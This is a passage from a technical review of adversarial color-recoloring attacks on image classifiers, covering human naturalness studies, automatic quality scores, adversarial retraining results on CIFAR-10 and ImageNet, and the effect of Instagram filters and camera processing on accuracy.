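In cAdv's own study, workers identified the real photo in about 53% of trials. The *SCOOTER* ratings give a roughly comparable figure of about 96%, which is how often a randomly chosen real photo would be rated higher than a randomly chosen cAdv image if ratings followed a bell curve. This estimate is crude because the ratings cluster at the ends of a five-point scale, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap between the two figures.

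The classifier may account for much of the difference between the two studies. Bhattad's group attacked an ordinary ResNet50, on which cAdv nearly always succeeds. Fazlija and colleagues attacked one trained to resist small noise, and cAdv with its usual settings succeeded on fewer than a third of the photos. They suspect that this network forces attacks to make more obvious changes. They noticed that cAdv's color patches were stronger than in the original paper, though the original examples may also have been chosen for their looks.

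The instructions also matter, because people told to look for modifications are far more alert than someone scrolling through holiday photos. Participants answered an advertisement titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the researchers told them to count filters and unusual coloring as modifications. Half the photos were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Participants looked at each image for about six seconds on average, instead of seeing a pair for three seconds.

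Under these instructions, a photo with a harmless Instagram filter should count as modified, so a color-filter attack could fail the test while looking exactly like an ordinary edit. A recoloring attack needs to be no more suspicious than the edits people commonly make, but *SCOOTER* included no such edits for comparison. It also didn't test ACE, AdvCF, ReColorAdv or ColorFool.

Repeating the *SCOOTER* test with cAdv images made against an ordinary ResNet50 would be an easy way to find out which explanation is right. If the average stayed near −1.7, the strong classifier would not explain the low score, and the high score in cAdv's own study would seem to result from hurried viewing and mismatched pairs.

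*How Real Is Real?* (2024), an earlier description of the *SCOOTER* framework, says that few papers on unrestricted attacks test their images on people and that none of these tests give statistically significant insights. That is a little harsh on the two Mechanical Turk studies, which collected enough judgments to support some conclusions, as the margins above show. Their weaker point is the task they gave the workers. The task is also the weaker point of the FilterFool study, which asked viewers only how closely the attack imitates real filters.

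### Automatic scores as stand-ins for people

Asking people to judge images is slow, and many papers use computed quality scores instead. Huang and colleagues, for example, use three scores to compare their lightness attack with others. LPIPS measures how much the altered image differs from the original in a neural network's internal features. PIQE and NIQE rate an image without comparing it to the original, based on signs of damage such as noise, blur and blocky compression.

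The usual versions of PIQE and NIQE work on a grayscale copy of the picture, so they barely detect the changes made by cAdv and ColorFool, which leave lightness alone. Huang and colleagues criticize ACE for producing purple rivers and green skies, but neither score would detect those colors. LPIPS does respond to color, but it measures distance from an original the viewer won't have, so it would penalize a pleasant warm tint as well as an ugly one.

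NIMA, a quality score trained on human ratings, can't be trusted on images that an optimizer has produced, particularly if the attack uses the score as a guide, because it reacts too strongly to invisible changes. Zhao's group could push every photo below NIMA's quality threshold with noise of one brightness step, which no viewer would notice. ColorFool's quality score also stayed the same without its rules for sensitive regions, which is another reason for caution.

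Fazlija and colleagues compared computed scores with their human ratings. Natural Color Fool scored best of the six attacks on the Fréchet distance, which compares the features of a whole set of altered images with those of real photos, but people found its images the least natural. Sample size may explain part of this mismatch. The distance tends to be larger for small sets, regardless of how the images look, and Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 successful images while the attack with the worst distance had about 240.

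Comparing scores image by image avoids this problem, but the scores still agree poorly with human ratings. The study tested 15 scores that compare an altered image with its original. The most consistent, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with human ratings (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.46 for the random color shifts, 0.13 for Natural Color Fool and −0.06 for cAdv. The best of the 15 for cAdv reached only 0.17.

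GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, worked better. Given instructions based on those for the participants, it rated 96% of the real photos as real and about 90% of the cAdv images as modified, and it ranked the three color attacks in the same order as people did. Rating all 2,966 photos in the collection would cost about $5, compared with £215 for a study with people. But GPT-4o identified only 29% of the images from the most convincing diffusion attack as modified, while people still tended to recognize them. A model like this could screen out obviously unnatural attacks before a human study, but it would need different instructions to distinguish a suspicious recoloring from a harmless filter.

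### A study of suspicion and labels

A better study would show each viewer one picture at a time without mentioning tampering. The researchers could present it as a task of labeling what each picture shows. A button for reporting problems would stay on the screen, with reasons such as "blurry", "sideways" and "looks edited". The share of viewers who press it for a recolored photo would measure unprompted suspicion. Ratings like those in *SCOOTER* could follow at the end, on new photos, to show how many more attacks people catch when told to look for them.

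Most of the pictures should be untouched, because viewers who keep seeing odd colors will soon guess the study's purpose. A session of 100 photos might contain 80 untouched ones, 10 altered by an attack and 10 with ordinary filters. Each viewer would see only one version of each photo, and different viewers would see different versions. A separate group could see random recolorings about as strong as the attack's, which would show whether searching for colors that fool a classifier makes pictures look worse than random recoloring does.

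Viewers who report an edit could also click on the part that bothers them. This would directly test the explanation about local stains and unnatural global colors, and show whether Shamsabadi and colleagues chose the right four categories for ColorFool to protect. If viewers click just as often on objects outside those categories, such as purple bananas, the list is too short.

None of the studies of cAdv and AdvCF described here asked viewers what the pictures showed, although an attack only succeeds if people still give the right answer. Recoloring can change that answer: if an attack turns an orange yellow and the classifier calls it a lemon, many people may agree. Few viewers know all of ImageNet's thousand categories, so a study could let them choose between the original label, the classifier's new label and "neither", with example pictures for each label. Asking the same question about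 unaltered photos would show how often people make the same mistakes without an attack.

Researchers should randomly sample the photos from those on which the attack works, and report its success rate with the results. Otherwise an attack can look natural because it fails on every photo that needs a large change. Researchers should also test each attack at several strengths. In the *SCOOTER* data, the color attack images that people found more natural fooled about as many other classifiers as the less natural ones, with rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.08. This hints that natural-looking attacks needn't transfer worse. But most of the images fooled none of the four other classifiers, so there was little variation to correlate with naturalness.

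The number of viewers needed would depend on how large a difference still counts as a match. Suppose people report 10% of ordinary filtered photos, and an attack passes if its rate is within five points of that. If answers were independent, about 780 answers for each kind of photo would give a 90% chance of confirming a true match. Tripling this to allow for multiple answers from the same viewer or about the same photo gives about 2,300 for each kind, or 230 viewers who each see ten photos of each kind. At *SCOOTER*'s cost per participant, the study would cost about £1,000 per attack, and somewhat more if labeling takes longer than rating.

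## Retraining experiments on worst-case color filters

A defender can also retrain a classifier on recolored images so that it resists them. Zhao and colleagues retrained a classifier on AdvCF images, which made it much harder to fool with AdvCF and ColorFool, slightly harder with ReColorAdv, and no harder with pixel noise.

### A new filter for each training image

Zhao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photos, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as airplane, dog and truck. They trained the network on 50,000 photos, used 500 to choose its final version, and tested it on the other 9,500.

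Each time a photo comes up in training, AdvCF searches for a color filter that makes the current network misclassify it, using 50 steps with $K=64$ and $\epsilon=8$. The network then trains on the filtered photo with its correct label. Training runs for 30 epochs, so each photo gets 30 filters, each aimed at the network's weaknesses at that point.

The steps are a tenth as long as in the ImageNet attacks, which makes the search finer. A step spread evenly over the 192 parameters moves each by about a fifteenth of its permitted range, so 50 steps can still cross the filter space from corner to corner about three times. The filters can be strong, since $\epsilon=8$ lets a channel value change by up to 0.48, or 122 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

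AdvCF training is slow because each update of the weights requires 50 gradient computations to find the filters and one more to adjust the network. The pixel-noise training that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison requires seven to find the noise and one to adjust the network, so AdvCF training needs about six times as much computation per update.

They kept the version of the network that was most accurate on the 500 unaltered validation photos. Another version may have resisted AdvCF better, so the results could slightly understate what the training can achieve.

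### Protection against other attacks

The table shows the accuracy of three networks: one without adversarial training, one trained on pixel noise of up to 8/255, and one trained on AdvCF.

| Training | Unaltered | Under AdvCF | Under ColorFool | Under ReColorAdv | Under pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| On pixel noise | 86.7% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% | 49.6% |
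| On AdvCF | 87.2% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

With 9,500 test photos, the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. But each row describes a single trained network, and retraining it could change the result by more than that.

Under the AdvCF attack, the retrained network classifies 54.0% of the photos correctly. Adversarial training sometimes makes a network's gradients misleading to an attack without removing the weakness. The ColorFool result is evidence that this didn't happen here, because ColorFool uses no gradients and accuracy under it rose from 7.4% to 42.4%.

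Zhao and colleagues attribute the protection against ColorFool to both attacks changing colors fairly globally. On photos this small, ColorFool's segmentation network may also find few of the regions that ColorFool is supposed to protect. If it finds none, the attack shifts the a and b values by the same amounts across the whole picture. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, ColorFool succeeded about as often with its region rules as without them, which fits this explanation.

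AdvCF training helped much less against ReColorAdv, which Zhao and colleagues describe as more local. ReColorAdv can also shift one color without shifting others that share its red value, and training on separate red, green and blue curves doesn't expose a network to such edits. Attack strength may also matter, because ReColorAdv reduced the undefended network's accuracy to almost zero, while AdvCF reduced it to 7.1%.

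Training on AdvCF did not protect against pixel noise, and training on pixel noise protected only slightly against AdvCF. Zhao and colleagues conclude that defenders have to consider several types of attack.

### ColorFool against networks trained on noise

Noise training made the network more vulnerable to ColorFool, which cut its accuracy to 0.7%. Shamsabadi and colleagues had found a similar pattern with random color shifts. They tested three versions of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. The first had ordinary training. The second used Prototype Conformity Loss, which is meant to keep the network's internal features for different categories well apart. The third combined this loss with adversarial training.

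| Attack | Ordinary training | Prototype loss | Prototype loss and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 96.9% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Random hue and saturation shifts | 86.7% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| ColorFool without region rules | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| ColorFool | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

These are attack success rates, so higher numbers are better for the attacker. The defenses nearly halved the success rate of small noise but did not reduce ColorFool's, and the rate for random shifts rose. ColorFool already succeeded on nearly every photo, so its rate could hardly have risen.

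Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that ColorFool is robust to adversarial training, but they trained on unaltered photos and photos with pixel noise, not on recolored ones. Zhao's later experiment shows that training on recolored photos can work. ColorFool fooled the AdvCF-trained network on only about half of the photos that the network had classified correctly.

### Stronger and finer filters

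Zhao and colleagues also attacked the retrained network with filters other than the kind it had trained on. Raising $\epsilon$ lowered its accuracy, and so did using more curve pieces at the same $\epsilon$. In their first draft, they add that accuracy stayed far above the undefended network's 7.1% at every setting they tried.

Some decline is unavoidable at a higher $\epsilon$, which allows all the old filters and more. More importantly, some protection remained outside the training limits. A network that had merely memorized how to undo the filters within those limits might have failed as soon as the filters exceeded them.

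Filters with $K = 8$, 16 or 32 pieces all lie within the 64-piece space, so the training already covered them. The network is more accurate against these coarser filters, which shows that the attacker benefits from fine control over the curve. Accuracy under smooth filters with few pieces may matter more to a defender who cares about plausible photo edits.

The first draft contains two results that are missing from the main text of the final paper. One is a fooling rate of 30.5% for the retrained network and 86.0% for the undefended one. These rates don't match the accuracies in the table, which imply that AdvCF fooled the two networks on 38% and 93% of the photos they had classified correctly. The draft's figures may come from a different sample or an earlier run, but both sets of figures show that retraining greatly reduced the fooling rate.

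Zhao and colleagues also presented pictures of how each network's first layer responds to a few photos. They found the retrained network's responses smoother and more closely aligned with the objects, and suggested that uniform color changes have a smoothing effect. That explanation is doubtful, because a color curve doesn't blur anything, and its steep pieces increase contrast. First-layer responses are also weak evidence of how a network classifies an image. Photos that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another would be a better test of whether filter training makes a network rely less on texture.

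### The cost on unaltered photos

Training on AdvCF lowered accuracy on unaltered photos from 95.6% to 87.2%, so the network's errors nearly tripled. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the incoming photos are attacks. If training costs $c$ points of accuracy on unaltered photos and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors when the share of attacked photos exceeds

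$$p = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Here $c$ is 8.4 and $g$ is 46.9, so $p$ is about 15%. A website that receives one attack per thousand photos would make far more mistakes with the retrained network than with the original. The calculation changes if a mistake on an attacked photo does more harm than one on an ordinary photo, as it might in a content filter. It also assumes that attackers have the network's weights. Transferred attacks succeed less often, so retraining can prevent fewer mistakes.

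### Small photos and a single recipe

A CIFAR-10 photo has only 1,024 pixels, so with 64 pieces per curve, each piece controls an average of 16 pixels in its channel, compared with about 1,400 in the 299-by-299 photos used in the ImageNet tests. A fine curve can almost adjust small groups of pixels separately, and a network trained to withstand this may not have learned the same thing as one trained on full-size photos. CIFAR-10's ten categories are also easier to tell apart by shape than many of ImageNet's thousand, such as its different fruits.

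Zhao and colleagues trained on only one combination of $K$ and $\epsilon$. Training at a lower $\epsilon$ might reduce accuracy on unaltered photos by less while still covering most plausible edits. An experiment with eight pieces would test whether the fine detail is worth defending against.

cAdv is missing from the comparison because its colorization network doesn't accept such small photos. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a distantly related experiment, in which a learned model adds color to grayscale photos of house numbers to help train a digit classifier. This improved accuracy on real color photos by close to 3% over the usual training methods. Training for the reverse change, from color to grayscale, brought no gain, which the thesis explains by the many house-number photos that are nearly gray already. Digits are readable without color,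 and none of the test photos were attacks, so the result is weak evidence about how a network trained on cAdv's images would do.

### Training on color and noise together

If color training and noise training protect against different attacks, a defender might combine them. Laidlaw and Feizi had already combined the two in 2019 with ReColorAdv, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

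| Training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | Pixel noise | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| On pixel noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% |
| On both attacks combined | 88.5% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| TRADES, on pixel noise | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% |

Noise training protected against ReColorAdv better than training on ReColorAdv itself. The best results came from TRADES, a noise-training method that also penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the original and altered photos.

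The likely reason is ReColorAdv's small original limit of about 0.06, measured in CIELUV. A recoloring that mild is close to a small pixel perturbation that depends on color, so a network that resists all small changes also resists many of these. AdvCF's filters can change a value by 0.48, far more than noise training covers. Zhao et al.'s noise-trained network was also more accurate under ReColorAdv than their AdvCF-trained one, but its accuracy was only 20.1%. They had tripled ReColorAdv's limit for their ImageNet comparison, and a similarly high limit on CIFAR-10 would explain the lower accuracy.

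Applying both attacks to the same photo during training produced a network that was less accurate under each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. It was also nearly as accurate on unaltered photos as the network trained only on ReColorAdv, so the training may have failed to make it robust.

Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks that first convert every photo to grayscale. One trained on ReColorAdv was 38.9% accurate under the attack, compared with 45.8% for the color version. Removing color doesn't stop ReColorAdv because the attack can also change brightness.

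*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) added color jitter, which randomly alters a photo's colors, to training against pixel noise on CIFAR-10. The jitter slightly lowered accuracy under pixel noise. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 51.5% without jitter. With additional training photos, it was 57.0% instead of 58.7%. The paper did not measure whether jitter helped against color attacks, which would be a defender's reason to accept the lower accuracy.

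More recently, researchers have also looked for defenses against several kinds of attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes recoloring among the attacks in its experiments. *TaFD* (2026) presents a defense against mixed attacks and discusses robustness in a setting that includes both AdvCF and RetouchUAA.

### Color training on ImageNet

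Zhao and colleagues used CIFAR-10 partly because they considered adversarial training on ImageNet an open problem. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ImageNet classifier on worst-case color changes, though with simpler edits than AdvCF's. Their attack combines up to six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation by up to 10 degrees, and pixel noise of up to 4/255. The hue change turns every color around the color wheel by the same angle, which can be any size. Saturation and contrast can rise or fall by up to 30%.

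For each photo, a gradient search chooses how strongly to apply each change. The order matters because each change is applied to the result of the previous one, so the attack can also search for the most harmful order. The ImageNet training used random orders to save time. Hsiung and colleagues started from a ResNet50 that had already undergone noise training, because training from scratch was unstable. Training took about three days on 64 GPUs.

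| Changes available to the attacker | Undefended | Trained on noise | Trained on all six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| All except noise | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| All six | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Hsiung and colleagues emphasize the large gains against combined changes, but the gains against color changes alone are small. Under the hue attack, the retrained network was 51.0% accurate and the undefended one 50.9%. Under the combined hue and saturation attack, retraining raised accuracy by 2.4 points, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered photos by 16.1 points. By the formula above, retraining would reduce total errors only if at least 87% of the photos were attacks of this kind.

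Most of that loss of accuracy was already present in the noise-trained starting network. Adding the other changes lowered its accuracy on unaltered photos by only 2.4 points and raised its accuracy under the hue attack by 12.9 points. Color training without the noise might therefore be a much better trade-off for a defender who isn't worried about pixel noise.

The accuracies under the hue attack may be somewhat too high for all three networks. The search shifts the hue by at least 45 degrees per step, so it could skip a narrow range of hues that would fool the network. Since the hue change has only one parameter, a researcher could test every degree for each photo.

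*CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for combined attacks, lists similar results for the ImageNet network. The network was 36.2% accurate under the five changes other than noise and 20.9% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong noise attacks. It therefore keeps some protection against noise, which AdvCF training alone did not provide.

### The missing random-filter control

AdvCF training exposes the network to strong color changes chosen to fool it. Zhao and colleagues tested random filters as an attack but never trained a network on them, so their experiment can't show how much of the rise from 7.1% to 54.0% depends on searching for the worst filter. Training on random changes alone might also help considerably, as it did in Hosseini and Poovendran's retraining experiment.

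Hsiung and colleagues ran a control of this kind. They applied their own set of changes to the CIFAR-10 training photos, with random settings and in random order, then trained a network on the altered photos with an ordinary adversarial-training method. The table compares the accuracy of this method and worst-case training under the strongest combination of the five changes other than noise.

| Training | Unaltered | Under worst-case changes |
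|---|---|---|
| On noise only | 84.9% | 8.1% |
| On noise, then on randomly altered copies | 85.4% | 47.5% |
| On worst-case changes | 83.4% | 67.8% |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that searching for worst-case changes is essential, and the search does add 20 points. But training on randomly altered copies gives about two thirds of the improvement over noise training, without any loss on unaltered photos. Random changes would probably have done better if the network had kept seeing new ones, as it did in worst-case training, but Hsiung and colleagues made the randomly altered copies in advance and reused them.

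A defender could also choose something between random and worst-case changes. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2024) describes ColorAT, a defense for systems that check whether a camera sees a live face or a fake such as a printed photo. Instead of finding a separate color change for each image, ColorAT finds one change that does the most harm to a whole batch. For a batch of $n$ images, the losses have a fixed order:

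$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\phi)\Big] \;\le\; \max_{\phi}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\phi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\phi_i} L_i(\phi_i)$$

Here $L_i(\phi)$ is the loss on image $i$ after the color change $\phi$. The left side is the average loss under random changes, the middle is the loss under ColorAT's shared change, and the right side is the loss when each image gets its own worst-case change, as in AdvCF training. A shared change exposes weaknesses that many images have in common, such as poor accuracy under magenta light, but it can't exploit a quirk of a single image.

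A fair random control for AdvCF has to use filters as strong as the adversarial ones. Drawing all 64 parameters of a curve independently would make the filters too weak, because the steep and flat pieces would mostly cancel out and the overall color would hardly change. Worst-case training would then perform better simply because its filters were stronger.

One solution is to let AdvCF find its filters as usual and then swap them among the photos in each batch. The network would train on equally strong filters, but each photo would get one chosen for another photo. If the network still reached about 50% accuracy under AdvCF, tailoring filters to individual photos would contribute little. Some swapped filters would still exploit weaknesses that photos share, so another network should train on random smooth curves that change the photos by the same average amount. If the swapped filters worked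 better than these curves, the difference would come from the shared weaknesses.

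## Ordinary photo edits and whether filter training helps with them

Photo edits that aren't meant to fool a classifier still cause mistakes, though far fewer than optimized edits do. In the AdvCF paper, the Instagram filter Nashville lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2%, and Toaster lowered it to 87.8%. Accuracy fell to about 8.6% when Zhao and colleagues optimized curves toward the same styles.

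The paper describes the plain filters as having little impact on accuracy, which is true compared with the attack. But Nashville raised the error rate from 4.9% to 13.8% and Toaster raised it to 12.2%, and a company that sorts millions of photos would notice if its errors more than doubled.

### Twenty Instagram filters on ImageNet

In *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on a much larger scale by applying 20 Instagram filters to every photo in ImageNet. They tested a ResNet50 trained only on unfiltered photos. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% on the original validation photos to an average of 67.2% on the filtered versions.

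A few filters caused much of the accuracy loss. Toaster lowered accuracy by 29.0 points and Gotham by 21.1. Accuracy averaged 62.4% under the ten most harmful filters, so it must have averaged about 72.0% under the other ten, a loss of only 4 points. Wu and colleagues were surprised that the 1977 filter, which changes the colors only slightly, lowered accuracy by 5 points.

Toaster's 29-point loss is four times the loss that Zhao and colleagues measured. The photos may explain part of the difference, because Zhao's classifier started at 95.1% accuracy and was probably more confident about them. The two groups may also have used different versions of the filter, since Zhao's came from a plugin for the photo editor GIMP that imitates Instagram's effects. Comparing results requires the filtered photos or the code, because filters with the same name can alter photos differently.

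Both groups also applied every filter to every photo. People choose a filter that suits the picture, and few would use Toaster on all their photos. Toaster counts as much as the mildest filter in the 67.2% figure, so accuracy could well be higher on photos that people have filtered themselves.

### Removing a filter's style from the features

Wu and colleagues also found that the filters that most changed the features in the network's last block of layers, such as Toaster, Gotham and Lord Kelvin, reduced accuracy the most. This suggested correcting the features instead of the photo.

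The repair uses instance normalization, a standard step in programs that repaint a photo in the style of another picture:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+\beta_i$$

Here $x_i$ is one feature map, a grid of numbers showing where in the photo the network detects some pattern. The formula subtracts the map's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies by a new scale $\gamma_i$ and adds a shift $\beta_i$. If a map has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a filter doubles all its values and adds 3, the mean becomes 5 and the standard deviation becomes 1. Normalizing with $\gamma_i=0.5$ and $\beta_i=1$ restores the original map exactly. Real filters don't just scale and shift each feature map, so the correction is only approximate.

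The right scale and shift depend on the filter, so Wu and colleagues trained a small network, the de-stylization module, to predict them from the photo. In most classifiers, they add the corrected map to the old one instead of replacing it, which protects what the classifier has already learned. Accuracy fell to 36.2% when they left this addition out of a simpler version.

The table compares the module with other remedies for ResNet50.

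| Remedy | Accuracy on filtered photos |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Recomputing the network's normalization statistics for each filter | 68.9% |
| Repainting the photo with an image generator | 35.5% |
| De-stylization module, trained on a small filtered set | 71.4% |
| Retraining the whole network on the same small set | 72.5% |
| Retraining the whole network on the full filtered set | 74.5% |
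| A separate retrained network for each filter | 75.6% |

Plain retraining on the small set, which has only about six photos for each category and filter, recovered 60% of the lost accuracy, more than the module did. The module, however, adjusts far fewer weights and disturbs the rest of the network less. Wu and colleagues showed this by training on half of the categories and testing on the other half. The module reached 71.4% on the held-out categories, while retraining the whole network lowered accuracy from 67.6% to 60.0%. That drop may have little to do with filters, since a network trained on only 500 categories learns to favor them.

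Retraining on ordinary filters therefore works, at least for the filters in the training set. Wu and colleagues tested on the same 20 filters they trained on, so the results don't show how the retrained networks would handle a new filter. Their tables also leave out the networks' accuracy on unfiltered photos.

A defender could instead try to remove the filter from the picture. *CAIR* (2022) presents a fast network to do this. Removal may add new flaws, as Wu and colleagues suspect the image generator in the table did. Some filters also destroy information. Gotham and Willow discard color, so a removal network has to guess the original colors.

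### Geolocation, retouching and camera processing

Filters also interfere with programs that estimate where someone took a photo. *The Geo-Privacy Bonus of Popular Photo Enhancements* (Choi, Larson and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a collection of 8.5 million social media images and reported that editing prevented a program from locating up to 19% of the photos it could otherwise locate. The edits included cropping, which can cut out a landmark, so color accounts for only part of this figure. The privacy gain is also modest, because the program could still locate at least 81% of those photos.

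Human retouching is harder to study than ready-made filters because someone has to do it by hand. The best-known collection is MIT-Adobe FiveK, which contains 5,000 photos, each retouched by five experts. Xie and colleagues show a few of these photos for which three common networks give different answers for different experts' versions. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how often this happens.

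Before anyone edits a photo, the camera's software has already balanced its colors, adjusted its tones and compressed it. *HeteroSwitch* (2024) divides this processing into six stages and finds that omitting or changing a stage makes a model less accurate, especially if the stage handles color or tone. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) uses ImageNet pictures rephotographed under different lights and camera settings. It concludes that the random edits developers usually apply to training photos, called digital augmentations, don't cover the resulting changes, and that choosing better camera settings can considerably improve accuracy.

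Such results depend on the equipment. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) repeated such a test with a different camera and lens, and an earlier advantage over automatic exposure disappeared. In the original photos, automatic exposure often left the target dark, perhaps because the camera had measured the light over a different area.

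Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 networks that turn pictures into features for other programs to use. Many of these networks record how a photo was processed, for example how strongly it was compressed or sharpened. A mismatch in processing between training and test photos usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For some networks, accuracy fell much more when training photos from the wrong categories shared the test photo's processing and those from the right category didn't.

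Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. The networks had to match each photo to its partner from the other camera. One network was nearly perfect at this, but its accuracy fell below 85% when the wrong choices came from the same type of camera as the photo it was matching. The study didn't test color filters, but they could have a similar effect. If people put warm filters mainly on pictures of food, a warm cast might push a model toward food labels.

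Recent vision-language models seem to tolerate simple tone changes well. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Strong darkening lowered the average score of nine of them by 1.6 points on a set of multiple-choice questions, while removing the picture lowered it by about 47. Inverting the colors lowered it by 10.1, though some of the questions may have been about color, in which case the inversion changed the right answer.

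*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that such models handle common distortions well because their training data contain so many of them. If so, a model trained on billions of web images has probably already learned from some of the filters people use. No one appears to have published measurements of how Instagram filters or human retouching affect these models, so this remains a guess.

### Which edits a color curve can make

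Training on AdvCF can only prepare a network directly for edits that its filter space contains. Because a pixel's new red value depends only on its old one, the filter can't change saturation. A program that changes saturation moves each channel toward or away from the pixel's gray value $Y$:

$$R' = Y + s\,(R-Y), \qquad Y = 0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

A red pixel (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and a yellow pixel (0.6, 0.6, 0.2) have gray values of 0.32 and 0.55, so halving their saturation ($s=0.5$) should change their red values to 0.46 and 0.58. Both red values started at 0.6, and a curve can give only one output for 0.6. The best compromise, 0.52, misses each target by 0.06, or 15 of 255 brightness steps.

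A curve can still change how colorful a particular pixel is. If it turns 0.6 into 0.7 and 0.4 into 0.3, a dull red (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) becomes a stronger one. But this is a side effect of higher contrast, and the same curve would change gray pixels too.

The curve also can't lift pure black, because it always maps 0 to 0. Faded filters do lift it, for example by turning every value $x$ into $0.1+0.9x$. With 64 pieces, the curve can come close to this filter by climbing to 0.114 within its first piece, at a slope of 7.3, and then continuing at a slope of 0.9. The ratio of these slopes is 8.1, well within the limit of $\epsilon=16$ but just beyond the limit of 8 that Zhao and colleagues used in training. Everything except the darkest few brightness levels would then look faded, while pure black pixels stayed black.

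| Edit | Can the three curves make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter or darker midtones | Yes | The curve can bend between its fixed ends |
| More contrast | Yes, closely | The curve can be steep in the middle |
| Warm or cool cast | Mostly | Pure black and pure white stay neutral |
| Faded blacks | Nearly | Pure black stays black |
| Saturation, sepia, black and white | No | The new red value depends on green and blue |
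| Vignette, local retouching | No | The change depends on position |
| Grain | No | Equal pixels change by different amounts |
| Sharpening | No | The change depends on neighboring pixels |

Of the six everyday enhancements that Agarla and Cavallaro combine in GLoFool, the curves can reproduce only tone curves and increases in contrast. Among Wu's Instagram filters, the curves cannot reproduce Amaro because it brightens the center and darkens the border. They also cannot reproduce Gotham, one of the most harmful filters.

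Researchers could measure the overlap without training any network. For each photo and its retouched version, they would find the curves that best turn one into the other, then compute

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_j \big(y_j-F(x_j)\big)^2}{\sum_j \big(y_j-x_j\big)^2}$$

where $x_j$ is an original channel value, $y_j$ the retouched value, and $F$ the fitted curve for that channel. A value of 1 means that the curves reproduce the edit perfectly, and 0 means that they do no better than leaving the photo alone. For the two red values in the saturation example, $R^2$ is 0.66. FiveK, which *Unpaired Image Enhancement Featuring Reinforcement-Learning-Controlled Image Editing Software* (2019) used to train an automatic retoucher, would provide 25,000 edits for this test. The fitted curves would also show what value of $\epsilon$ covers most human edits, which the attack papers choose by other criteria.

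### The missing test, and the closest evidence

Zhao and colleagues end the 2023 version of their paper by suggesting that AdvCF training might make models more robust to natural color variation. Nobody appears to have published a direct test since. The retraining experiments on worst-case color changes measured accuracy under attacks, and Wu's experiment used ordinary filters without searching for harmful ones.

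The closest experiment changed the lighting rather than applying filters. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that renders objects under adjustable light and computes how to change the light to fool a classifier. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. One group of networks trained on those photos alone, another also got 100 rendered images under random lighting, and a third also got 100 under worst-case lighting. They tested the networks on 500 real photos of oranges lit with patterns from a projector.

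Averaged over five networks, accuracy on the photos was 4.6% for networks trained without rendered images, 40.4% for those trained with random lighting, and 65.8% for those trained with worst-case lighting. All three groups were about 77% accurate on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test photos, so the extra images did not noticeably reduce accuracy there.

This is encouraging for worst-case training, because the test photos were real and Liu and colleagues hadn't optimized them against the networks. The jump from 4.6% to 40.4% may come partly from the rendered images themselves, but the 25-point gap between random and worst-case lighting must come from the choice of light. However, every test photo showed an orange. A network that had become more likely to predict "orange" would score higher without handling lighting any better, and the ordinary test would barely reveal this because only one in 100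 of its photos shows an orange. Projected patterns are also more unusual than ordinary household lighting, which may favor training on unusual light.

### Why worst-case filters might help

The best argument for searching for filters that fool the network, instead of choosing them at random, is that random choice seldom produces rare edits. If one random filter in 200 resembles Toaster, only about one photo in seven will ever receive such a filter during 30 epochs of training. A search keeps selecting such filters for as long as they cause mistakes. Ordinary training photos may not supply the missing variety, since *SNAP* (2025) found that the camera settings in ImageNet and other common datasets cluster at a few values, with long tails of rare ones.

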